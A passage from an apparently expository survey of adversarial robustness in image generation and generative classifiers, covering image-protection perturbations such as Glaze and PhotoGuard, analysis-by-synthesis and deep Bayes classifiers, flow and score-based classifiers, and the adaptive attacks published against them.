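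Those rates also include variation from the starting noise, which can make two pictures from the same prompt disagree, and a fair estimate would subtract it. Some of the prompts are also contorted, offering a choice between "a cat and a dog" and "a dog and a cat" to test the word "or". *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (Vemishetty, 2025) suggests that the failure rate may be high even on ordinary prompts. Three versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 and two Janus Pro models struggled to draw a single geometric shape in the right place. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and compared the results, so some of the errors may be GPT-4o's rather than the image models'.

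A more robust text encoder is one remedy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues fine-tune CLIP's encoder so that a prompt S′ with a typing error gets nearly the same embedding as the original encoder f gave the correct prompt S:

minimise over θ the sum over prompts of max ‖ f(S) − f_θ(S′) ‖²

The method is adversarial training for text, with the maximum taken over every S′ within one inserted, deleted or replaced character. Trying every change would be too slow, so the method tests 50 random positions, picks the most damaging, and tries 50 random characters there. Because the new encoder imitates the original on correct text, it can replace the original in Stable Diffusion without retraining the image generator. In news classification, accuracy under a one-character attack rose from 44.5% to 63.3%. The generated images also improved under such attacks. When training omitted the rule against creating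 new words, the encoder lost accuracy on images.

*Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding Level Augmentation* (2025) instead varies the embeddings while training the generator. On altered prompts, the resulting models beat those trained without this variation in about 65% of cases for Stable Diffusion 3 and 66% for SDXL (50% would mean no effect). Neither approach would help with the fighting cat example, which has no typing error and involves failures in both reading the prompt and drawing the image.

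### Pictures that resist editing and imitation

Many generators also accept pictures. A user can upload a photograph for editing, or train the model further on an artist's work until it imitates the style. The perturbation usually comes from the picture's owner, who adds a faint change δ before publishing the picture in the hope that edits or imitations will come out badly.

One such perturbation attacks the encoder that turns the picture into a latent code. With z* for the code of some useless target, such as a plain grey image, and b for the budget, the owner solves

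minimise ‖ enc(x + δ) − z* ‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ b

This is the latent attack on autoencoders again. If J is the encoder's Jacobian, a small change δ alters the squared distance by about 2(enc(x) − z*)ᵀJδ. The change within the budget that lowers it most is

δ = −b · sign( Jᵀ(enc(x) − z*) )

PGD takes many smaller steps of this kind. If the code reaches z*, an editor that works only from the code will edit a grey image. PhotoGuard, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this attack and another that needs more computation, because it runs through the denoising steps and targets the finished edit. Glaze, by Shan and colleagues (2023), is meant for artists. It shifts a picture's code toward that of the same picture repainted in another style, so that a model trained on the protected pictures learns the wrong style.

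AdvDM, by Liang and colleagues (2023), raises the denoising loss instead. Training a diffusion model lowers the average of ‖r‖², where r is the error in the predicted noise:

r = ε_θ(zₜ, t, τ(c)) − ε, with zₜ = √ᾱₜ · enc(x + δ) + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The owner keeps the weights fixed and chooses δ to make this average as large as possible. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to δ is

2 √ᾱₜ · Jᵀ Kᵀ r

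where K is the matrix of derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to zₜ. The owner runs PGD with this gradient, drawing a new noise level t and new noise ε at each step. The factor √ᾱₜ is 0.9 when ᾱₜ is 0.81 but only 0.1 when ᾱₜ is 0.01, so heavily noised codes give the owner little leverage. Since a weighted average of denoising errors gives the ELBO, the perturbation tends to make the picture look improbable to the model, much as Pope and colleagues did with flows. An imitator who trains on such pictures may then fit the perturbation along with the style.

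### Removing the protection

The owner must choose δ before publication, whereas the imitator can respond to it afterwards. This is the reverse of an adaptive attack, in which whoever chooses the perturbation moves last. Hönig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that the imitator's advantage is decisive. They tested Glaze and two similar tools by asking people to compare imitations by models trained on protected and unprotected art. Simple processing defeated all three tools. One effective method adds random noise to the picture and then runs an ordinary upscaling program, which cleans and sharpens it.

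This could work because the added noise obscures the perturbation. A budget of 8/255 lets the perturbation change each pixel by at most about 0.03, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The shapes and brushwork that an imitator wants extend over many pixels and mostly survive, and the upscaler fills in natural-looking detail in place of the perturbation.

Adding noise to a protected picture and running a free upscaler takes little effort, so the protection does little to make imitation harder. A tool that only made imitation harder could still be worthwhile, and PhotoGuard's creators presented theirs as a way to make misuse harder. Artists also cannot repair the protection later. A new version may resist today's processing, but it does not protect pictures that imitators have already downloaded.

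## Generative classifiers on handwritten digits

Unlike an image-synthesis model, a generative classifier has a correct label to produce. MNIST was the most favourable test of the four premises behind such classifiers. Digits of one class vary little, so even a small VAE can model them well, and images of two different digits usually differ in many pixels.

### Analysis by synthesis

When Schott and colleagues built their classifier, they knew of only one defence that had held up under re-evaluation, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. That network classified about 89% of MNIST digits correctly when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3. Schott and colleagues doubted that it had learned what digits look like. Almost every MNIST pixel is close to black or white, and an ordinary network that first rounds each pixel to one or the other gets much of the same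 protection.

Their own classifier, analysis by synthesis (ABS), picks the digit whose model can best reproduce the picture. It works as follows:

1. Train ten VAEs, each on the images of a single digit, with codes of only eight numbers.
2. Given a new picture, try 8,000 random codes in each VAE and keep the one with the best score.
3. Improve that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
4. Compare the ten final scores and choose the digit with the highest.

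The encoders play no part after training. Write G_c(z) for the picture that the decoder for class c makes from code z, and σ for the standard deviation of the noise that the VAE assumes around that picture. Apart from a constant that is the same for every class, the score is the ELBO at the best code:

s_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − ‖z‖² / 2 ]

The first term is the Gaussian reconstruction error. The second penalises codes far from zero, which are rare under the prior.

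Suppose an attacker adds a change of ℓ2 length ε to an image of class y, which alters its distance from any fixed picture by at most ε. Before the attack, the best code z for the correct class gave a reconstruction at distance d_y. That code is still available afterwards, and its reconstruction is now at most d_y + ε away, so

s_y(x + δ) ≥ −(d_y + ε)² / 2σ² − ‖z‖² / 2

Let d_c be the distance from the original image to the nearest picture that a wrong class c can produce. After the attack, that class still cannot get closer than d_c − ε:

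s_c(x + δ) ≤ −(d_c − ε)² / 2σ²

The label cannot flip while the first bound exceeds the second, which means as long as

ε < (d_c − d_y) / 2 − σ²‖z‖² / ( 2(d_c + d_y) )

The first part is the simple rule for a classifier that compares distances. The second part is the amount by which the penalty on codes reduces the guaranteed radius. With distances of 3 and 7, σ = 1 and ‖z‖² = 8, the average for eight-number codes under the prior, the radius falls from 2 to 1.6.

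On the MNIST test set, Schott and colleagues report an average guaranteed radius of 0.69, compared with 0.48 for an earlier discriminative method of similar accuracy. This figure assumes that the search finds the nearest picture each wrong class can produce. If it misses one, d_c is too large, and so is the guaranteed radius. They consider this unlikely because the space they search is smooth, has eight dimensions and is sampled heavily, but they haven't ruled it out, so 0.69 is a careful estimate rather than a proven bound.

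### How much change an attacker needs

Schott and colleagues tested the classifier's robustness in practice by running more than a dozen attacks and keeping the smallest successful change for each image. They measured changes with the ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0 norms, the last of which counts how many pixels differ. Some attacks followed gradients, while others used only the final label or transferred examples from another network. Because ABS's label depends on the outcome of a search, its gradient can't be computed directly, so the gradient attacks had to estimate it numerically.

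One attack made for ABS uses the encoders to find the most likely wrong digit, moves the image 1% of the way towards that digit's reconstruction, and repeats this until the label flips. A binary search then removes as much of the change as possible.

The table gives the median change needed, which is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%.

| Model | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
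| Ordinary network | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 0.9 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 | 0.19 | 10 |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
| ABS | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |
| ABS, rounded pixels | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 |

All the models had about 99% accuracy on clean digits except the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image and had 96.9% accuracy.

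Mądry and colleagues' network was less robust than an ordinary one to changes in a few pixels, a kind of attack it was not trained on. But neither version of ABS was best on every measure. Fooling plain ABS took by far the largest ℓ2 changes, but when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, its accuracy was only 8%, against 88% for the adversarially trained network. The version with rounded pixels had 77% accuracy at that limit and would have beaten the adversarially trained network at 0.35, because that network's accuracy drops sharply soon after the 0.3 it was trained for. Rounding makes ABS less robust to ℓ2 changes, probably because an attacker who pushes a black pixel just past 0.5 gets a fully white one.

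These medians are upper bounds, and they depend heavily on the attack. Against the adversarially trained network, PGD gave a median ℓ2 change of 4.8, while the boundary attack needed only 1.4. Numerically estimated gradients may likewise have made ABS look more robust than it is. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, get a better gradient by letting the search finish, stepping back a little from the best code and descending to it again. This last descent is short enough to differentiate through, which lets them compute how the best code shifts when a pixel changes. They report that their attack breaks ABS more effectively than earlier ones. They tested it on their own small networks, which only told 3s from 5s, so there is no corrected figure for the ten-digit model, but its median of 2.3 is probably too high.

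The smallest ℓ2 changes that fooled the ordinary network were almost invisible, and those that fooled the adversarially trained network were visible but made little sense. Those that fooled ABS often redrew part of the digit, leaving the image near the point where a person would hesitate between the old class and the new one. By the usual definition, many of these images are hardly adversarial examples. The researchers based this comparison on their impression of sample images, not on measurements.

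They also tested unnatural inputs by starting from noise and adjusting the image to make a model at least 90% confident that it showed a given digit. The two discriminative networks reached that confidence on unrecognisable images, but ABS did not.

### Deep Bayes

Li and colleagues built a cheaper classifier on the same principle, which they call deep Bayes. They wanted to know whether it matters how the model connects the image x, the label y and the latent code z, so they compared four generative versions:

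- GFZ: p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z, y)
- GFY: p(y) p(z|y) p(x|z, y)
- GBZ: p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z)
- GBY: p(y) p(z|y) p(x|z)

In the F versions, the decoder takes both the code z and the label y as input. In the B (bottleneck) versions it takes only the code, so the label can affect the image only through z. The last letter shows whether the code (Z) or the label (Y) comes first. ABS corresponds to GFY. Li and colleagues also built three discriminative models with latent codes for comparison.

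Deep Bayes keeps the encoder at prediction time and replaces the long search with importance sampling. For each class, the encoder proposes ten codes, and the classifier computes

p(x, y) ≈ (1/10) Σₖ p(x, zₖ, y) / q(zₖ|x, y)

Dividing by q corrects for the encoder proposing some codes more often than others. With enough samples, the average approaches the true likelihood under the model. Ten samples is far fewer than 8,000, but using so few leaves the encoder open to attack and makes each score partly random.

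Besides its two likelihood thresholds, deep Bayes has a third rule for rejecting inputs, which uses only the ten label probabilities. It compares them with the average probabilities for training images of the predicted class, and rejects the input if the KL divergence between the two is too large. For example, if training images of 7s get 99% confidence on average, an input classified as a 7 with 55% confidence would have a large divergence. Non-generative classifiers could use this rule too, since it doesn't require likelihoods.

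GFZ and GFY classified fewer than 50% of clean natural photographs from CIFAR-10 correctly, and even a much deeper autoregressive model reached only 72.4%. Li and colleagues therefore tested the fully generative versions on just two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and frogs, where accuracy exceeded 90%. The table shows accuracy under PGD or a variant of it with momentum, whichever lowered accuracy more. For airplanes and frogs, the attacks started only from images that every model had classified correctly.

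| Version | MNIST, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | Airplanes and frogs, ℓ∞ budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 8% | 15% |
| GFY | 6% | 16% |
| GBZ | 5% | 38% |
| GBY | 2% | 14% |

The generative versions generally did better than the discriminative ones across the range of budgets, and attackers needed larger changes to fool them. But their MNIST accuracy is poor next to the adversarially trained network's 88%. At a budget of 0.05, PGD left the four versions with 67% to 84% accuracy. The other budget, 0.1, is about three times the usual one for CIFAR-10.

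GBZ looked best overall, but PGD alone reduced its accuracy on MNIST to 31%, and adding momentum reduced it to 5%. Such a large gap between two similar attacks suggests that PGD was missing adversarial examples. Li and colleagues checked for gradient masking and concluded that it was an unlikely explanation, because attacks that used substitute networks or numerically estimated gradients did worse than white-box PGD. That check shows that the gradients were useful, but a better white-box attack could still exist.

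The likelihood thresholds caught MNIST attacks once the perturbation budget reached 0.3, when the distortion was already obvious. On images of airplanes and frogs, they missed attacks at 0.1, even though those changes were also visible. The divergence rule caught over 95% of Carlini–Wagner attacks on MNIST, but these are relatively easy to detect because the attack stops just past the decision boundary, where the two leading labels are almost equally probable.

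In these tests, the attacker did not know about the detector. Li and colleagues also designed one attack that targeted the classifier and the detector together. It got past the detector more often but fooled the classifier less often, and they took this as a sign that such an attacker could not defeat both.

### The adaptive attack

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen published defences they re-examined, although nearly all had already faced some kind of adaptive attack. For Deep Bayes, one of the thirteen, they attacked GBZ together with the divergence rule, using the original code and models, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

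The CIFAR-10 model was a hybrid. To avoid the low accuracy on photographs, Li and colleagues had fed their generative classifier the internal features of VGG16, an ordinary discriminative network, instead of pixels. The hybrid reached about 90% accuracy on clean images and seemed much more robust than VGG16 itself.

More PGD steps and more samples did little to lower accuracy at first. Tramèr and colleagues then tried thousands of random perturbations per image, and accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%. It fell because the model's scores were noisy, not because of the perturbations themselves. With only ten codes sampled per class, the model misclassified an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the label came out wrong. Sampling more codes would fix this but slow down predictions.

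They next took the score apart. For each sampled code it combines four terms:

score = − reconstruction error − label error + log p(z) − log q(z|x, y)

The label error comes from p(y|z), the part of the model that predicts the label from the code. It was the only term that varied much across classes, so the other three had little influence on the label.

This bears directly on premise 3. GBZ models the whole image, but its decoder doesn't receive the label, and a code proposed for the wrong class can evidently reconstruct the image about as well as one proposed for the right class. The reconstruction error then cancels in Bayes' rule, just as a shared background does. This leaves a small classifier on top of latent codes, much like the one that Kos and colleagues attached to a VAE and easily fooled.

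Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on the label error alone, averaging over 100 codes per class so that the examples would work despite the noise. Accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets. On MNIST, Li and colleagues' own momentum attack had already lowered accuracy almost as far, so the new damage there was mainly to detection. The divergence rule caught only 20% of the new attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

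Fooling the classifier and the detector together took one more idea. On CIFAR-10 the attacker picks a clean image xₜ from another class and looks for a small change that gives the original image the same VGG features Φ:

minimise ‖ Φ(x + δ) − Φ(xₜ) ‖²

If the features match, everything computed from them matches too, including the label probabilities that the detector inspects. This attack succeeded every time. On MNIST, each adversarial example it produced got past the whole system with 90% probability, and the remaining failures seemed to come from the model's noise. Fixing the random draws raised the success rate to 100% without changing the model's accuracy.

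The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence about generative classifiers themselves, because the attacker only had to fool VGG16. The MNIST model's failure is stronger evidence, because that model has no discriminative network in front of it. Some of the original claims still stand, mostly because they were not tested. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack the airplane-and-frog classifiers, the other three factorisations or the two likelihood thresholds, and they leave ABS as an exercise for the reader. The case for ABS is stronger than the case for deep Bayes, since each digit has its own decoder, the score contains no separate label term, and the bound limits what any ℓ2 attack can do if the search works as assumed.

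### Comparing models with people

Schott and colleagues' impression that attacks on ABS make sense to people has had a more systematic test. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, generated images on which two classifiers disagree and then asked people what they saw. To get a picture that model A takes for a 3 and model B for a 7, they started from noise and followed the gradient of

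min{ p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3) }

where p_A(3) is the probability, according to A, that the picture contains a 3. The smallest of the four numbers is high only if both models are confident and disagree. At least one of them must then be wrong, so nobody has to assume, as the usual budgets do, that a small change leaves the true label alone.

Golan and colleagues did this for every pair of nine MNIST models and showed 720 of the pictures, along with 100 ordinary test digits, to 30 people. Each person rated how likely each digit was to be present, and could rate all of them at zero. The researchers then calculated how well each model's probabilities correlated with these ratings.

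When two discriminative models classified an image differently, it usually looked like nothing at all, even if one of them had also been trained on non-digit images. When ABS and a discriminative model classified an image differently, people almost always saw the digit ABS had assigned. ABS predicted people's ratings best overall. A discriminative model built from ten separate networks did no better than the usual kind, so having a separate network for each digit does not seem to explain ABS's advantage.

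No model, including ABS, predicted a person's answers as well as the average rating of the other participants did. ABS was also worse than the discriminative models on the ordinary test digits. Its advantage was therefore limited to unnatural images, so this is good evidence about such inputs but only indirect evidence about small perturbations.

The second-best of the nine models was a crude generative model that scores an image by its pixel-by-pixel similarity to each class's training images. Golan and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with seven models and 60 people, leaving out ABS because it does not scale to photographs. The crude model came last this time, so part of the success on MNIST must be due to the digits. The winner was a hybrid trained both to classify images and to model their distribution. Its lead came from the ordinary photographs, and on the controversial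 pictures alone it did not differ significantly from adversarially trained networks.

### Harder images

In Schott and colleagues' preliminary test on CIFAR-10, ABS classified only 54% of clean images correctly. Ju and Wagner tried to extend the method to harder datasets with E-ABS. A Berkeley thesis on the same problem, *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, reports progress from simple digits to structured colour images and identifies two obstacles to handling CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

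One problem is that a powerful generator can produce images outside its training distribution. If the decoder for 3s can also draw a passable 5, then a 5 has a close match in the wrong class. In the bound, d_c then shrinks towards d_y and the guarantee disappears. Chen and colleagues, studying attacks, found the same weakness in "holes" in the latent space, whose codes produce images unlike the training data or even from classes the model has never seen. They report that these holes are difficult to detect. Using codes of only eight numbers presumably helps keep an MNIST decoder to its own digit, but a decoder for photographs of frogs needs far more flexibility.

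The other obstacle is measuring how similar two images are. Moving a frog one pixel to the left can produce a large ℓ2 distance, while a faint adversarial pattern produces a small one. When their thresholds missed visible attacks on airplanes and frogs, Li and colleagues suspected that pixel-by-pixel error was the wrong measure for photographs. The thesis reports that a better measure of similarity significantly improved generative classifiers on complex images. However, the guarantee for ABS follows from the ℓ2 distance, so a classifier that uses another measure needs a new bound. If a neural network computes that measure, an attacker can target the network.

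## Generative classifiers on natural photographs

A generative classifier needs more than a better measure of image similarity. It also has to learn what distinguishes the classes, and maximum-likelihood training on photographs barely rewards this.

### What a label is worth

Specifying one of ten equally common classes takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A CIFAR-10 image takes about 9,550 bits under a model that scores 3.11 bits per dimension, so the label is worth at most 0.035% of the total. The training loss for an image x with label y has two parts:

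−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

A model that ignores the label and gives every class a probability of 1/10 loses only 3.3 bits on the second part. An improvement of 0.001 bits per dimension on the first part makes up for this. A model that makes a confident mistake, giving the correct class a probability of one in a million, loses 20 bits. A model that cannot yet distinguish the classes therefore does best by spreading its probability across them.

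Fetaya and colleagues measured the effect using a version of Glow in which each class has its own Gaussian in the latent space. They also trained PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, to condition its pixel predictions on the class.

| Model and training | Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, likelihood alone | MNIST | 96.9% | 0.95 |
| Flow, extra weight on the label | MNIST | 99.0% | 1.10 |
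| Flow, likelihood alone | CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Flow, extra weight on the label | CIFAR-10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| PixelCNN++, likelihood alone | CIFAR-10 | 25.5% | 3.05 |
| PixelCNN++, extra weight on the label | CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 3.34 |

For the flows with extra weight on the label, they changed the loss to

−log p(x|y) / D − log p(y|x)

where D is the number of values in the image. On CIFAR-10, one bit of label information then counts as much as 3,072 bits of image. Another version of the flow reserved a few latent dimensions for the label, which gave slightly better results on both measures (84.0% and 3.53 on CIFAR-10).

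When trained only for likelihood, PixelCNN++ was the best density model for CIFAR-10 and the worst classifier. Raising its accuracy to 86% worsened its likelihood by 0.29 bits per dimension, or about 890 bits per image. That is far more than the information in a class label, so the network presumably has to trade off features that separate the classes against features that best predict pixels.

The limit of 3.3 bits applies to MNIST too, but these flows encode an MNIST image in only about 1,000 bits, so the label can account for roughly ten times as large a share of the total as it can for a photograph. Digits are also easier to tell apart. Fetaya and colleagues point out that the average image of each digit predicts most of the pixels, whereas knowing that a photograph shows a cat does little to predict the cat's position or pose.

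### Wrong labels and blended images

Even a flow that classifies well may not give an image a noticeably low likelihood under the wrong class. For the correct class to have a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough for its log-likelihood to exceed that of every other class by

log C + log( (1 − δ) / δ )

where C is the number of classes. With ten classes and δ = 0.00001, this is about 14 nats. Fetaya and colleagues give the figure as about 6, which is its value in base-10 logarithms. Either way the gap is tiny. At 3.53 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image has a log-likelihood of about −7,500 nats, and a difference of only 0.1 bits per dimension between two photographs amounts to 213 nats.

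The researchers plotted the likelihoods of test images under the correct class and under the most likely wrong class, and the two distributions were almost identical. This undermines Li and colleagues' test, which rejects an image if its joint log-probability with the predicted label is abnormally low. An image can have a normal joint probability with the label "frog" even when the classifier assigns a 99.999% probability that it is not a frog.

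A density model should at least give a low likelihood to a blend of two photographs from different classes,

x_α = α x₁ + (1 − α) x₀

with α between 0 and 1. On MNIST, the likelihood fell as the blend moved away from either real digit. Fetaya and colleagues tested 100 blends for each of 1,487 pairs, and in only 0.5% of pairs did every blend pass the likelihood threshold. On CIFAR-10, the blends were slightly more probable on average than the real photographs, and every blend of all 1,179 pairs passed. The threshold was not lenient, since it rejected 21.4% of real test photographs.

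Nalisnick and colleagues' variance argument may explain part of this, since an even blend of two unrelated photographs has about half the variance of either. A blend of two digits contains large grey strokes, which are rare in MNIST.

### Attacks on the label and the detector

These blends matter because they give an attacker a route from one class to another. Fetaya and colleagues adapted two attacks to fool the classifier and its likelihood threshold together. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, they added a penalty for every image whose likelihood was too low:

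max{ 0, −log p(x′) − T }

where T is the threshold. For the boundary attack, they treated "non-image" as an additional class and assigned rejected inputs to it. This attack normally starts from random noise, which the detector always rejects, so they started it from a real image of the target class instead. Each step then had to keep both the wrong label and the detector's approval.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that changed the label and escaped detection, for the flow with extra weight on the label and the flow with reserved dimensions. The ℓ2 budget was 1.5 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10, where 0.13 is about a quarter of the usual budget for that dataset.

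| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, aimed at the label only | 0% and 1% | 0% and 0% |
| Boundary, aimed at the label only | 43% and 36% | 67% and 72% |
| Carlini–Wagner, aimed at both | 17% and 14% | 6% and 3% |
| Boundary, aimed at both | 0% and 0% | 100% and 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the adapted boundary attack always succeeded, even though the detector rejected more than a fifth of clean photographs. If the researchers had used only the Carlini–Wagner attack, the detector would have seemed to work. They note that Li and colleagues, who obtained similar results on airplanes and frogs, did not try the boundary attack.

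The 0% on MNIST makes the digit models look safer than they are, because undetected adversarial examples exist that the adapted boundary attack failed to reach. That attack has to cross a region of low likelihood between two digits, and it gets stuck there. The simpler version can pass through that region, and it produced undetected adversarial examples for 36% to 43% of the digits.

### Digits on photographic backgrounds

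Fetaya and colleagues built a dataset to isolate one of the many differences between MNIST and CIFAR-10. They replaced the black background of MNIST digits with greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10. The same pixels still identify the digit, but the image as a whole is much harder to model.

A flow with extra weight on the label classified 98% of these pictures correctly, compared with 99% on plain MNIST. Its score worsened from 1.10 to 4.58 bits per dimension, and blends became as probable as on CIFAR-10. Blurring the backgrounds made the images easier to model again, with a score of 1.67 at the strongest blur. The problem with blends therefore comes from the amount of detail unrelated to the class, not from the difficulty of telling the classes apart. The researchers report no attacks on this dataset, so it is only an inference that the digits also become easier to attack. They conclude that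 density modelling and robust classification may fundamentally conflict, and prove that even a near-perfect density model need not be robust.

If irrelevant detail is the problem, one remedy is to discard it before fitting the generative model. *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier* (Wang, 2020) fits a generative classifier to the ten logits of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The classifier rejects an image whose likelihood under the predicted class is lower than that of 99% of the class's correctly classified training images. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 95%, and the classifier rejected more than 98% of house-number images, to which density models of pixels often assign higher likelihoods than to photographs. It also rejected PGD examples more often as the perturbation budget grew.

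But Wang reports no attack aimed at the detector. An attacker who matched the logits of a clean image from another class would get past both the classifier and the detector, just as matching VGG features defeated Li and colleagues' hybrid classifier.

### More noise, more confidence

Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, scaled a flow-based classifier up to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their loss is

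L = L_X + β · L_Y

where L_X rewards modelling the images and L_Y rewards separating the classes. A small β favours the density model, and a large one favours classification. This let them vary how generative the classifier was while leaving the architecture unchanged.

They ran a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack on 200 images, each with a random target class, and then added a penalty that pulled the image's likelihood towards the median for training images. Without the penalty, the attack succeeded on every image for every model in the table. The last two columns give the AUROC of a detector that flags unusually high or low likelihoods, where 50% is chance. The other attack results are for the attack without the penalty, with a minimal confidence requirement.

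| Model | Clean accuracy | Bits per dimension | Average change per pixel | Confidence in the wrong label | AUROC, attack on label | AUROC, attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 67.3% | 4.3 | 0.016 | 100% | 92% | 75% |
| β = 2 | 71.7% | 6.1 | 0.014 | 100% | 77% | 37% |
| β = 8 | 74.6% | 12.4 | 0.009 | 72% | 65% | 38% |
| β = ∞ | 76.3% | 47.0 | 0.007 | 61% | 56% | 53% |
| ResNet-50 (discriminative) | 77.4% | – | 0.008 | 67% | – | – |

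Fooling the most generative classifier took about twice as large a change as fooling ResNet-50. This advantage shrank as β grew and disappeared at β = ∞, which suggests that modelling the images made the attack harder. These figures are upper bounds on the change needed, because the attack used one fixed penalty weight for every image rather than searching for the best one. The extra resistance came with a drop of ten percentage points in accuracy on unaltered images.

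Confidence in the wrong labels was also higher. The attack required only that the target class come narrowly first, but at β = 1 and β = 2, confidence rose to almost 100% while the attack was reducing the size of the change to the image.

The structure of the classifier helps to explain this. Each class is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1 in every direction of the latent space, and the flow's stretching term is the same for every class. With equally common classes, the log-odds between classes a and b at code z are therefore

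( ‖z − μ_b‖² − ‖z − μ_a‖² ) / 2 = (μ_a − μ_b) · z + constant

This is a linear function of z, like the log-odds of 2x in the example with two normal distributions, so a code far from both means can still get extreme confidence. Mackowiak and colleagues found that the region of greatest confidence in the target class is not necessarily near that class's mean.

The detector compensated for this only partly. At β = 1 it was still somewhat useful against an attacker trying to evade it, and the attacker had to make nearly twice as large a change to the image as before. At β = 2 it did worse than guessing, because the attacked images had more typical likelihoods than real ones. The attack had uniformly lowered the images' contrast, which offset the drop in likelihood caused by the adversarial noise.

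### A score-based classifier with 95% accuracy

All these flows model density less well in exchange for accuracy, which may explain their fragility. Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, removed most of that trade-off. Their classifier uses a diffusion model, which they call score-based because its network estimates the score, the gradient of the log-density. Training one model per class, as in ABS, was unstable and led to overfitting, since each model was trained on only a tenth of the images. They therefore trained a single network that also takes the class label as input.

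To classify an image, they run the diffusion process from the image to noise without its random part. The process then works like a continuous version of a normalising flow:

log p(x|y) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·f(xₜ, t, y) dt

Here x_T is the noise the image becomes, p_T is a simple Gaussian density, and f gives the direction and speed at which the image moves at each moment. The integral corrects for stretching and squeezing along the way, like the determinant in a flow. The classifier repeats this calculation for all ten classes and picks the most probable.

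It classified 95.04% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and scored 3.11 bits per dimension. A standard discriminative network reached 95.42%. The best of Fetaya and colleagues' flows had reached 84.0%, at 3.53 bits per dimension.

Zimmermann and colleagues then attacked it with PGD. They computed the gradient through the whole process and checked it against numerical estimates. One forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a data-centre GPU, so they tested only 216 random images. The classifier got every one wrong, both at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and at 0.5 in ℓ2, so its true accuracy under this attack is very probably below 1.4%. Because a stronger attack could not lower the accuracy any further, the small sample and single attack matter little here, though they would seriously weaken a claim of robustness. Later diffusion classifiers, which compare denoising errors instead, had much higher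 robust accuracy in published tests.

For comparison, the paper lists an adversarially trained network with 82.32% accuracy under the ℓ∞ budget and 66.56% under the ℓ2 budget. The two columns seem to be swapped, since *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three later or similar methods, also trained with additional generated images, at only 61% to 63% under the ℓ∞ budget.

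The score-based classifier also did not assign high likelihood to blends, as the flows did. When Zimmermann and colleagues blended 500 pairs of photographs, the likelihood dipped between the two originals, as it should. High likelihood for blends therefore cannot explain why the classifier's labels are fragile. It may still matter for rejecting adversarial examples, because Zimmermann and colleagues did not test whether a likelihood threshold would have caught theirs.

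They offer two other explanations for why ABS did well on digits. One is that ℓ2 distance is a useful measure of similarity for MNIST but not for photographs. The other is that ABS limits how much the likelihood can change when an image moves a small ℓ2 distance, and the score-based classifier does not.

The other explanation comes from Chen and colleagues, who suspect that a robust generative classifier needs a low-dimensional latent space. ABS describes a digit with eight numbers, while the score-based classifier's latent code has 3,072, as many as the image itself.

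The flows of Fetaya and colleagues provide some evidence for these explanations. They modelled MNIST but had no small latent space and no likelihood based on pixel distance. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed the label of every digit tested while moving each image an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.5. The median change needed to fool ABS was 2.3 in Schott and colleagues' tests, although better attacks would probably lower that figure. Easy images alone were therefore not enough to make the labels robust. ABS has both features and the flows have neither, so the comparison cannot show which matters more.

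### Classifiers with an energy function

A different approach keeps the discriminative network and also trains it as a density model. The joint energy-based model (JEM), which Grathwohl and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives the logits of an ordinary classifier a second meaning. Write f(x)[y] for the logit of class y. JEM defines

p(x, y) = exp( f(x)[y] ) / Z and p(x) = Σ_y exp( f(x)[y] ) / Z

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives the usual label probabilities p(y|x), since the normalizing constant Z cancels. According to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), one network can then both classify and generate, and its training objective is log p(y|x) + log p(x).

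The second term is difficult because Z is unknown. Training avoids computing Z by generating images, starting from noise and repeatedly taking small steps towards lower energy (higher probability), with a little random noise added at each step. It then adjusts the network to lower the energy of real images and raise the energy of generated ones.

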